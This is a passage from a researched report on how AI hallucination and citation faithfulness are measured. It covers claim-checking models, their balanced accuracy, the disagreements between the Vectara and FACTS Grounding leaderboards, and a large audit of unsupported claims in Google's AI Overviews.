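Programs can estimate citation recall and precision, with some error. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. About a third of the citations that the program flagged as irrelevant were in fact relevant. The program couldn't recognise when a page supported only part of a sentence.

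### Scoring the checker

Simple accuracy is a poor way to compare checkers because most claims in most collections are supported. One test set of news summaries in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) has 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones. A program that approved every claim in it would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors.

Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of claim equal weight:

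balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims kept / all supported claims + unsupported claims caught / all unsupported claims)

The program that approves everything scores ½ × (1 + 0), or 50%, the same as guessing.

### Comparing sentences

Early checkers used entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another. At first these models did little better than chance on summaries. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to length. The models were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly on whole documents. In one example, a model put the probability that a document entailed a summary at 91%, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

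SummaC compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. If *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, the simplest version keeps the highest value for each of the *N* summary sentences and averages them:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*i*, *j*)

In the same example, the highest values for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The low value also shows which sentence is the problem. A trained version that uses all the values for a sentence instead of just the highest reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on the team's own collection of older summaries.

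### Asking questions

Another approach generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets" and a summary that reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The program picks a noun phrase from the summary, "the Bucks", and writes a question with that answer, "Who did the Knicks beat?" A second model answers the question from the source and gets "the Rockets". The program then scores how well the two answers match, in this case 0.20. If the source doesn't contain an answer, the score is zero.

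This should work well for wrong names and numbers. For the bakery summary, the program might generate a question about where the firm opened its plant, and a good answering model would find no answer in the source. The invented cause is harder to catch because "led to" isn't a noun phrase, so the program might never generate a question about it.

### Learning from made-up errors

Training a checker takes many examples of subtle errors, which people are slow to mark. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how to make such examples with GPT-4. The method splits a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes a document containing the sentences for all the facts, and the claim and this document make a supported example. GPT-4 also writes another document without one of the sentences, which usually leaves the claim unsupported. A small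 model trained on both kinds of example has to learn to combine evidence, because nearly the same document supports the claim in one case and not in the other.

The best of these models had 770 million parameters and came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The same team built the benchmark used for this test, LLM-AggreFact, by combining ten collections of claims that people had judged. It now includes an eleventh collection and is the usual benchmark for comparing checkers.

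| Checker | How it works | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simplest version | Sentence entailment | 67.9% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | Trained on made-up errors | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | General language model as judge | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | Answers closed questions with a probability | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Combines three models | 79.5% |

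The comparison is approximate because the first four scores are from 2024 and cover ten collections, while the last two are from November 2026 and cover eleven.

### The best checkers now

GauntletScore has the highest average so far, 79.51% on 29,320 claims, but it leads nimble-v4-max by only 0.06 points. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% confidence interval of about two points for this average, which is wider than the gap between first and fifth place on the published leaderboard. They sell GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the result.

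GauntletScore has models from different companies check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. This changes the kind of errors it makes more than the total. Averaged over the eleven collections, it kept 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones, while one of its three models working alone kept 89% and caught 67%. Their balanced accuracies were close, at 79.5% and 77.9%.

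Small models can do nearly as well. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A version without the reasoning scored 57.5%. Telling the untrained model to reason step by step made it worse.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow compared with most of AI. The best score is only about four points higher than GPT-4's in 2024. On one of the collections, ExpertQA, the leading systems all score around 60%, not far above guessing, which may mean that the human verdicts are unreliable. Scores could also be inflated, because the verdicts are public and some models may have seen them in training.

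The benchmark has a more serious gap for search answers, which often merge several pages. According to *MiniCheck*, the original ten collections don't require a checker to combine evidence from different documents.

The benchmark is also in English. Alfano and colleagues tested a larger version of MiniCheck, which was trained only on English, on answers in several languages. Its balanced accuracy was 79.1% in English, 71.5% in German and 66.1% in French. A general model with 72 billion parameters fell much less, from 79.6% in English to 75.6% in French, so harder questions in French probably don't explain all of MiniCheck's drop.

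### FaithJudge

FaithBench is a much harder test because its summaries are deliberately difficult. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested existing checkers on it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, and none had a balanced accuracy above 68.8%. They built a new checker, FaithJudge, which shows a language model how people judged other summaries of the same article. The prompt includes those summaries, the errors people marked in them, the relevant parts of the article and labels such as "unwanted" and "benign".

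For every summary in FaithBench, the judge saw the other nine of the same article with their human labels and had to decide whether the tenth was faithful. The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high reasoning setting. These were its verdicts:

| Human label | Flagged as unfaithful | Passed as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted error | 322 | 74 |
| No error | 27 | 176 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
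| Benign | 34 | 50 |

When o3-mini was used as a judge with labelled examples in its prompt, it caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted errors and passed 87% of those without, for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It scored at most 68.8% without the examples, so they probably account for most of the gain. GPT-4o also improved with examples, from 65.9% to 79.5%. With more examples in the prompt, the judge caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms. A majority vote among several judges scored about 80%, which was worse than o3-mini alone.

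The 84.0% figure excludes the questionable and benign summaries. In another test on nearly the same articles, the team counted both kinds as unfaithful, and balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%. FaithJudge also helped on RAGTruth, a collection of errors in AI answers and summaries. Its balanced accuracy for question answering was 85.4%, compared with 81.6% for the same model without examples.

A poster by Tamber and colleagues shows the sort of error FaithJudge can catch. According to a news article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant, the plant had been "slated for" the city of Xiamen until protests led the local government to move it somewhere more remote. Grok-3's summary described the plant as "relocated from Xiamen". FaithJudge flagged this because the article describes Xiamen only as the planned site. It also flagged the change from "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical" to "a carcinogenic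 chemical".

FaithJudge can compare models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a new search answer, because it needs summaries of the same text in which people have already marked the errors. A product that checks its answers before showing them has to use something more like the checkers tested on LLM-AggreFact.

### What splitting gains and loses

Splitting a long sentence into separate claims can reveal an unsupported claim that someone judging the whole sentence could easily miss. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about flight delays. In a one-sentence summary, some airlines say they can't control things such as the weather and labour problems, while experts disagree. One of the sentence's four atomic claims is that experts disagree about the weather. But the expert in the interview conceded that point ("Weather, I understand") and objected only to the excuse about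 labour.

The experiments on splitting claims are less encouraging. In tests for *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, while making the check two to four times as expensive. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did somewhat worse judging separate claims than whole summaries, although the instructions also differed. Splitting seems more useful for long summaries. In the news set, each "claim" is a summary of several sentences. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its models alone caught 21. Many of the improvements came from reading one sentence at a time.

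Splitting can also introduce errors. The program may skip a claim, as Xu and colleagues' splitter did with about one fact in six, or drop a word like "reportedly" that limited the claim. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to state one indivisible fact, keep the original meaning, be worth checking and make sense on its own. It also notes researchers haven't agreed on how small a claim should be. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

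### Why relation errors get through

Suppose the two sentences of the bakery story appear on separate pages:

> **Page 1:** The bakery firm, based in Leeds, opened a new plant in March.
>
> **Page 2:** The bakery firm cut 200 jobs in April.
>
> **Answer:** The firm opened a plant in Leeds in March, which led it to cut 200 jobs that month.

A careless splitter might produce three claims, and a checker would then look for the page that best supports each one.

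| Claim | Best page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The firm opened a plant in March. | Page 1 | Supported |
| The firm is based in Leeds. | Page 1 | Supported |
| The firm cut 200 jobs. | Page 2 | Supported |

The support rate is now 100%, up from 40% with the earlier five claims, although the answer and the facts are the same. All three errors were in the links between facts, and the splitter removed those links. The new claims link Leeds to the firm instead of the plant, and they omit the cause and the shared month.

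A better splitter would keep the claim that opening the plant led to the job cuts. But many checkers, including MiniCheck, compare a claim with one document at a time and accept it if any document supports it. Neither page mentions both events, so a strict checker would reject the claim. It would also reject the true claim that the firm cut jobs the month after opening a plant, since that also needs both pages. A lenient checker might accept both claims because each page contains half the words. The checker has to compare each claim with both pages at once to tell the true claim from the false one.

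A checker can miss mistaken identity in the same way, as in the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall has this weakness too, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it but is about a different person.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, studied errors of order and cause. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, shuffled the events and had GPT-4o mini write them up as if they had happened in the new order. In their example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John. Every event in the shuffled version is still true, but the outing comes first and so seems to have provoked the violence.

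The team measured how often each checker scored a correct summary above a shuffled one. Guessing would get 50%. FActScore got 50.5%, and the two versions of SummaC got 52% and 56%. The best existing checker, GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary at once, got 64.2%.

The researchers also built a checker, DoveScore, that compares the order of events. It separates events from lasting facts, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and calculates

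score = *α* × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − *α*) × *S*_d

where *α* is the share of claims that are events, *S*ₑ and *S*_d are the support rates for events and lasting facts, and *S*ₒ is 1 minus the share of pairs of events in the wrong order. The false answer about the Port Ellery ferry has two events, both true, so its ordinary support rate is 100%. The only pair is in the wrong order, which makes *S*ₒ zero and the whole score zero, provided the checker can see the years.

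In the experiment, the improvement was much smaller. DoveScore got 65.3%, only one point better than the same language model reading the whole text. The extra steps rely on that model, which is old and fairly small, to find and sort the events.

Newer models also have trouble with relationships between facts. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. The ordinary false claims had one obvious error, such as a wrong number. In the harder ones, the source supported the main point, but a less prominent part was false, usually a relationship between several facts. The table shows how many false claims three of the models rejected.

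| Model | Trials, ordinary | Trials, harder | Charts, ordinary | Charts, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 95% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87% | 74% | 87% | 61% |

Every model did worse on the harder claims, by 2 to 27 percentage points. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't reliably help, but explaining how the facts fit together did. So the models could usually find the evidence but had trouble combining it. The researchers also told Gemini to accept a claim only if the source supported every part, or to split the claim first. The strict instructions made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

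These results are still much better than FActScore's, and GPT-5.4 lost only a few points. A strong model that reads all the sources together can catch many relation errors. The weakest designs break an answer into small pieces and never put them back together.

### Judges that share the writer's assumptions

If a model adds Leeds because firms usually build near their headquarters, a judge trained on similar text may accept the addition for the same reason. The check would then miss the errors it was meant to find. McKenna and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, because the models tested more often wrongly reported that a text entailed a conclusion when they classed that conclusion as true.

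*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested seven models as fact-checkers. Most gave stable verdicts on more than 80% of the claims before seeing any evidence. Models whose initial verdicts were usually right didn't necessarily weigh the evidence reliably when it conflicted with those verdicts. This matters most when a summary adds something plausible or true, such as a well-known date that the source doesn't contain.

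Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's answers, and found little sign that models favour their own writing. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini's answers slightly above its own, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked its own last. But the error rates varied widely with the choice of judge. Gemini judged 6% of its own 511 answers unfaithful, while o3-mini judged 10% of the same answers unfaithful and Llama 14%.

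GauntletScore uses judges from several companies, which reduces the influence of any one model's quirks but helps less with assumptions they all share.

### Most flagged claims may be fine

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 11% of the claims in a set of answers are unsupported, and that a checker catches 84% of those and correctly passes 84% of the rest. Out of 1,000 claims, 110 are unsupported, and the checker flags about 92 of them. It also flags 16% of the 890 supported claims, which is about 142. Of the roughly 234 claims it flags, only 39% are unsupported.

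In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *s* the share of those that the checker catches and *c* the share of supported claims that it passes, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

The same calculation works for real checkers, if their average rates on LLM-AggreFact also apply to these 1,000 claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (of 110) | Supported claims flagged (of 890) | Share of flags that are right |
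|---|---|---|---|
| 84% on both kinds of claim | 92 | 142 | 39% |
| GauntletScore | 85 | 161 | 35% |
| One of its models alone | 73 | 97 | 43% |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but a flag from the single model is more likely to be right. Which is better depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. A hospital might well accept GauntletScore's extra false alarms, but an editor who has to look into each one might not.

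The flags are still useful. A person who reads only the flagged claims finds errors more than three times as often as one who reads claims at random. Among the claims the 84% checker passes, only about 2% are unsupported.

False alarms matter more when researchers use a checker to measure how often a model goes wrong. In the example, the checker flags 23% of claims, more than twice the true rate of 11%. If *f* is the share that it flags, one can correct for this:

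*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

But the correction needs the checker's *s* and *c* for the kind of text being checked, and these vary widely. GauntletScore caught 93% of the unsupported claims in a collection of Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite, but only 58% in the collection of news summaries.

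## How faithful are current models when given the documents?

Some benchmarks give a model its source text and score only what it writes from that text, so a bad search can't explain an unsupported claim. Vectara and Google each run a public leaderboard of this kind, but their rankings differ. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 ranked near the top of Google's leaderboard but did poorly on Vectara's. The scores in this section date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover models released since.

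Earlier benchmarks relied more on human annotators. For RAGTruth, published in 2024, annotators marked the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 answers and summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their marks are usually more trustworthy than a program's, but people would have to annotate the output of every new model. RAGTruth is now more useful for testing automated checkers such as FaithJudge, while the leaderboards are scored by a program.

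### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, replaced its leaderboard in November 2025, partly because the best models' scores had become so close. The new one uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. They cover subjects from sport to medicine and law, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens. Roughly half are easy to read, like a personal essay on panic attacks, and the rest are more like a reference manual on how a chip starts up.

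Each model has to summarise every article in no more than a fifth of its length. The prompt includes the words "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model therefore breaks the rules even if it adds a true detail, such as the correct "2016" in its summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith. Taken literally, the prompt also forbids conclusions that the article entails, although a good checker should accept those.

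Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. A model may decline to summarise an unreadable or irrelevant article, and refusals don't affect the rate. Since a model could lower its rate by refusing the hard articles, Vectara also publishes how often each model answers. Its list of the best 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

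At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all reason before they answer, had rates above 10%.

A rate of 3.3% means that HHEM flagged about one summary in 30, not one claim in 30. A summary with five invented facts counts the same as a summary with one, and a small error in a long, otherwise faithful summary might not bring the score below 0.5.

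Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so high rates help its marketing. Vectara also keeps the articles secret, which stops developers from training on them but makes HHEM's results hard for outsiders to check. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, which gives some reassurance about false alarms. But a low rate doesn't show that HHEM catches most errors, and the true rates could be higher for every model.

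### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) released the FACTS Grounding benchmark in December 2024 with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes the current version, which has the same examples but new judges. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include summarizing the document, answering a question about it, and rewriting it. One question is what a court concluded, and another is which famous economists appear in a text about economic systems.

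Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, assess every answer. They fail an answer if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if the answer doesn't do what the user asked. In one example, a user wants the main reasons for a fall in revenue, and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is faithful, but it fails because it doesn't give the reasons. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

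In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, with 74.2% of its answers passing. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were too close to rank, since each score has a margin of error of about two points. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points less than its predecessor, GPT-5. OpenAI's o4-mini came last of 15 models, with 29.3%.

The grounding score counts each answer as a pass or a fail. An answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails, and so does a faithful answer that is too vague. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* therefore misreads the score when it describes even the best models as getting facts wrong about one time in three. The share of individual facts that are wrong is probably much lower.

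### How much the judges matter

The FACTS judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had also rated. The precision and recall they report imply that people passed 252 of the answers and failed 68, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Version of the benchmark | Bad answers caught (of 68) | Good answers failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
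| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 |

The current judges have balanced accuracies of about 66% and 70%. They catch more bad answers than the original judges did, but they fail a lot of good ones. Of these 320 answers, the original judges passed an average of 86% and the current ones 70%, while the people passed 79%. So the original judges were probably too lenient, and the current ones are probably too strict.

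The change of judges explains why models seem less faithful in the headline scores from 2025 than in those from 2024. In December 2024, the top score was 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of results reported by developers, gives 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the current judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 74.2%, about 14 points lower on the same examples. The two sets of judges differed by a similar amount, 16 points, when they scored the same 320 answers.

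One could try to correct for the judges' mistakes with the formula at the end of the previous section. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 25.8% of the examples, this gives an estimate that only about 10% of its answers were actually bad. But for o3, which failed on 63.8%, it gives 116%, which is impossible. Perhaps many of o3's answers were faithful but unhelpful, or perhaps the judges are more likely to fail answers written in its style. Either way, we can't simply convert a FACTS score into an error rate.

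The ranking may be biased, because Google made the benchmark and its models lead it, a caveat that Hacks/Hackers raises. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which have the second- and third-highest scores, are also used as judges. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies to limit any favouritism. Some outside evidence suggests that Gemini's lead is real. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) by Tamber and colleagues lists hallucination rates for twelve models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the lowest, at 6.3% and 6.7%. The next lowest is 9.8%, for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

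### Knowledge and faithfulness

A model that knows more isn't necessarily more faithful. The FACTS suite also has a test in which models answer factual questions from memory, without documents or search. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2%, but the older model did better with documents. The contrast is even sharper for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3:

| Model | From memory | With the document |
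|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is weak, at about 0.28. With so few models, several of them from the same families, the correlation among models in general could easily be higher or lower. Still, general knowledge is a poor reason to choose a model for summarising contracts.

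### Why the rankings disagree

The three leaderboards overlap less than one would like, but some comparisons are possible.

| Model | Vectara, hallucination rate | FaithJudge, hallucination rate | FACTS Grounding, answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 11.9% | 45.6% |
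| GPT-5 | over 10% | – | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | – | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | – | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | – | 69.0% |

FaithJudge and FACTS rank the three models they share in roughly the same order. The benchmarks' rankings conflict most clearly on Gemini 3 Pro, which was fourth of 15 on FACTS but not in Vectara's top 25.

One likely reason is that the two benchmarks treat unhelpful answers differently. A short, cautious summary that leaves out most of the article isn't penalized on Vectara's leaderboard but could fail on FACTS. A model that tries to answer fully will therefore tend to do better on FACTS than on Vectara's leaderboard, even if its individual claims are no more reliable.

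The tasks also differ. Vectara's leaderboard tests only summaries, while many FACTS requests are questions that the model can answer from one part of a document. Vectara's prompt bans inference, whereas the FACTS instructions typically ban outside knowledge. A model that draws a sensible conclusion from the document might therefore pass on FACTS but fail on Vectara's leaderboard.

The scorers also differ, since HHEM is a specialised detector and the FACTS judges are general models. Each kind will make its own kinds of mistakes, and even on the same 320 texts, the GPT-5 judge failed far more good answers than the Gemini judge did. Running HHEM and the FACTS judges on the same answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scorers and how much from the tasks.

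Reasoning alone doesn't explain the rankings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can reason, but so can o3 and o4-mini, which have the two lowest scores on FACTS. Controlled experiments, such as Yuan and Zhang's, also give mixed results.

### Longer summaries, longer documents

When one unsupported claim can fail a whole text, longer texts fail more often. If each claim has a probability *q* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* claims contains at least one is

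1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.5%, a summary of ten claims has an error 4.9% of the time, and one of 40 claims 18.2% of the time. Two equally careful models could therefore have very different scores because one of them writes more. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, and it makes sense to look at that figure before comparing two rates. (Errors in real summaries aren't independent, since one mistaken identity can produce several, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

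Vectara also found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length and were higher for complex articles than for simple ones. The increase with length may occur because models lose track of long texts, but part of it may occur because longer articles allow longer summaries, which can contain more claims. Vectara limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length. Separating the two effects would require summaries of the same length for short and long articles.

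### Summaries of whole novels

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested much longer documents. They chose 16 novels, nearly all published around January 2025, so that the models wouldn't have seen them in training. The novels averaged about 100,000 tokens. They cut each one into passages of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o write two questions about each passage, one about its themes and one about its plot. Six models from 2024 then received the whole book and wrote a summary in answer to each question.

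GPT-4o checked every sentence of these summaries against the passage behind the question. On average, it judged 58% of sentences faithful for questions about themes and 55% for questions about plot. GPT-4o's own summaries scored highest, at 64% and 61%.

These figures are much worse than Vectara's, but they probably understate how faithful the models were. The model had read the whole novel, while the judge saw only one passage and could not have confirmed a true detail from another chapter. Sentences that matched none of the passage's key facts did especially badly, with only 27% passing for questions about plot. Some of those that failed were surely inventions, but others may have been true details from elsewhere in the book.

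Giving the judge the whole book isn't an easy solution. Measured against the verdicts of three experts, GPT-4o was 91.6% accurate when given the passage, while an existing method that used GPT-4o with the full text was only 52.9% accurate.

The study also sorted the errors by type. Additions to the text (extrinsic errors) made up 95% of all faithfulness errors. Only 5% were intrinsic, and these broke down as follows:

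| Type of intrinsic error | Share of intrinsic errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (wrong verb, preposition or adjective) | 54% | 2.7% |
| Entity (wrong name, number or pronoun) | 45% | 2.3% |
| Sentence (several errors that together contradict the text) | 1% | 0.05% |

Deng and colleagues take the 95% as a sign that models tend to invent plausible material more than they misreport what they read. That may be true, but the judge's narrow view would inflate the count of invented material in particular, because it would include true details from other chapters.

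The study also doesn't show that false links are rare. Its relation errors are wrong words for something that is in the text. An invented cause, like the one in the bakery summary, would normally count as extrinsic because the text doesn't contain it. Many of the 95% could therefore be false links between correct details.

The correlation between a summary's length and how many of the key facts it covered was close to zero. At least for these books, a model that wrote more risked more errors without telling the reader more of what mattered. The researchers also compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason. On a subset of the questions, the reasoning version scored 0.13 higher for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, but it covered fewer key facts. This is only one pair, but because the two models are so closely related, it is better evidence about reasoning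 than a leaderboard comparison of unrelated models.

### Errors of place, time and cause

None of these benchmarks reports wrong places, wrong times and invented causes separately. Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS give each text a single verdict. RAGTruth separates contradictions from baseless additions, and the book-length study puts all relation errors in one category. FRANK, the older collection of news summaries, comes closer, but it puts errors of place and time in one category and errors of cause and event order in another.

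The leaderboards therefore don't help much in choosing a model when the kind of error matters. An insurer that uses a model to summarise accident reports may care far more about invented causes than about wrong street names, and a model with a low overall error rate could still invent causes often. To find out, the insurer would have to label the errors in a sample of its own summaries.

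## How often do AI search answers go beyond the pages they cite?

Vectara and Google DeepMind give each model its documents, whereas a search product has to find its own pages before answering. Auditors of these products usually collect answers to hundreds or thousands of questions, download the cited pages and have a checker compare the answers with the pages.

### Correctness and support

Auditors need to score correctness against known answers and support against the cited pages, because either score alone can miss an error. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, one AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026. One of the three pages the overview cited, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. Comparing the overview with the correct date would reveal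 the mistake, but a checker that accepts any supporting page would miss it.

An answer key, however, covers only the question asked. If the overview had given the right year but invented a reason for the opening, it would still have counted as correct.

Some answers are both wrong and unsupported by the page they cite. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

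### An audit of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues ran the largest audit of AI Overviews described so far in this report. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. They could check 7,491 of these overviews, which contained 98,020 atomic claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited and chose one of five labels.

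| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues treat the last three labels as unsupported, which gives their headline figure of 11.0%.

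Because "Vague" counts as supported, the audit scores some over-inference as success. One example is the claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end. Another comes from the instructions to Grok, which include a made-up claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system. The matching source mentions only "several hardware upgrades", which might not include the camera, but the instructions label the claim "Vague". Counting every Vague claim as unsupported would make the rate 15.4%, but that would be too strict, since some of these claims probably do follow from their sources.

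Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, by labelling the claims again. After they settled their few disagreements, their labels matched Grok's on 98. In the other two, Grok had overrated how well the pages supported the claim. They found none of the 60 claims that Grok had labelled Ambiguous, Incorrect or Omitted to be supported. Grok therefore seems to flag supported claims only rarely, at least when people judge them against the same pages.

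The test says much less about errors that Grok missed. Only 40 of the 100 verdicts were Clear or Vague, although those two labels cover 89% of all claims. Grok made one mistake in each group of 20. If one in 20 of all the claims it accepted was really unsupported, the overall rate would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. (The mistakes may have been milder than that, for example a Vague claim that Grok labelled Clear.)

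### Pages the auditors couldn't read

Another problem makes the 11.0% look too high. The researchers didn't download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If an overview took a claim from a YouTube video, the checker would find no support for it.

Xu and colleagues estimate how much the unread pages could change the results. About 60% of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted came from overviews that cited at least one site with unread pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. That estimate is too generous under the study's own labelling rules, because a claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports should be labelled Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. If the unread pages could change the result only for Omitted claims, the rate would fall to about 6.7%,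 assuming that every unread page contained the missing fact.

Live information can also make accurate claims look unsupported. An overview may give the current temperature correctly, but the temperature has changed by the time the researchers download the weather page. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category, which consists mostly of weather searches, counted as supported. This distorts the category's result badly but has little effect on the total, because only 128 of the overviews were about climate. If those overviews had the usual number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims to about 10.3%.

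The choice of searches probably matters more. The researchers used trending searches, so more than half of the overviews were about sport or entertainment. Ordinary searches about tax rules or washing machines may give different results.

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1 (Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41). These scores barely correlated with how well the pages supported the overviews (about 0.045). A model can misrepresent a Reuters article as easily as a blog post, so directing it to more credible websites would probably do little to reduce over-inference.

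### Why so many answers have no errors

The average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, whatever happened to the others, the chance that all 13 were supported would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

If unsupported claims were distributed at random, about 22% of overviews would have been fully supported. The actual figure was 41.9%, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews.

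Differences in length explain part of the gap, since the overviews had from 0 to 64 claims. If half of them had 5 claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but about 32% would be fully supported even with independent errors.

The worst answers are further evidence that unsupported claims cluster in particular overviews. If errors were independent, more than half the claims in a 13-claim overview would be unsupported only about once in 5,500 cases, or once or twice in the whole audit. Xu and colleagues found 205 overviews in which more than half the claims were unsupported, including 64 with no supported claims. Short answers must account for some of these, but can hardly account for all of them.

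Some clusters of apparently unsupported claims come from the method. When a weather page changes, every figure in the overview may stop matching it, and several claims could have come from a single video that wasn't checked. Other clusters are real errors, such as the series of false claims about the Munich publishers.

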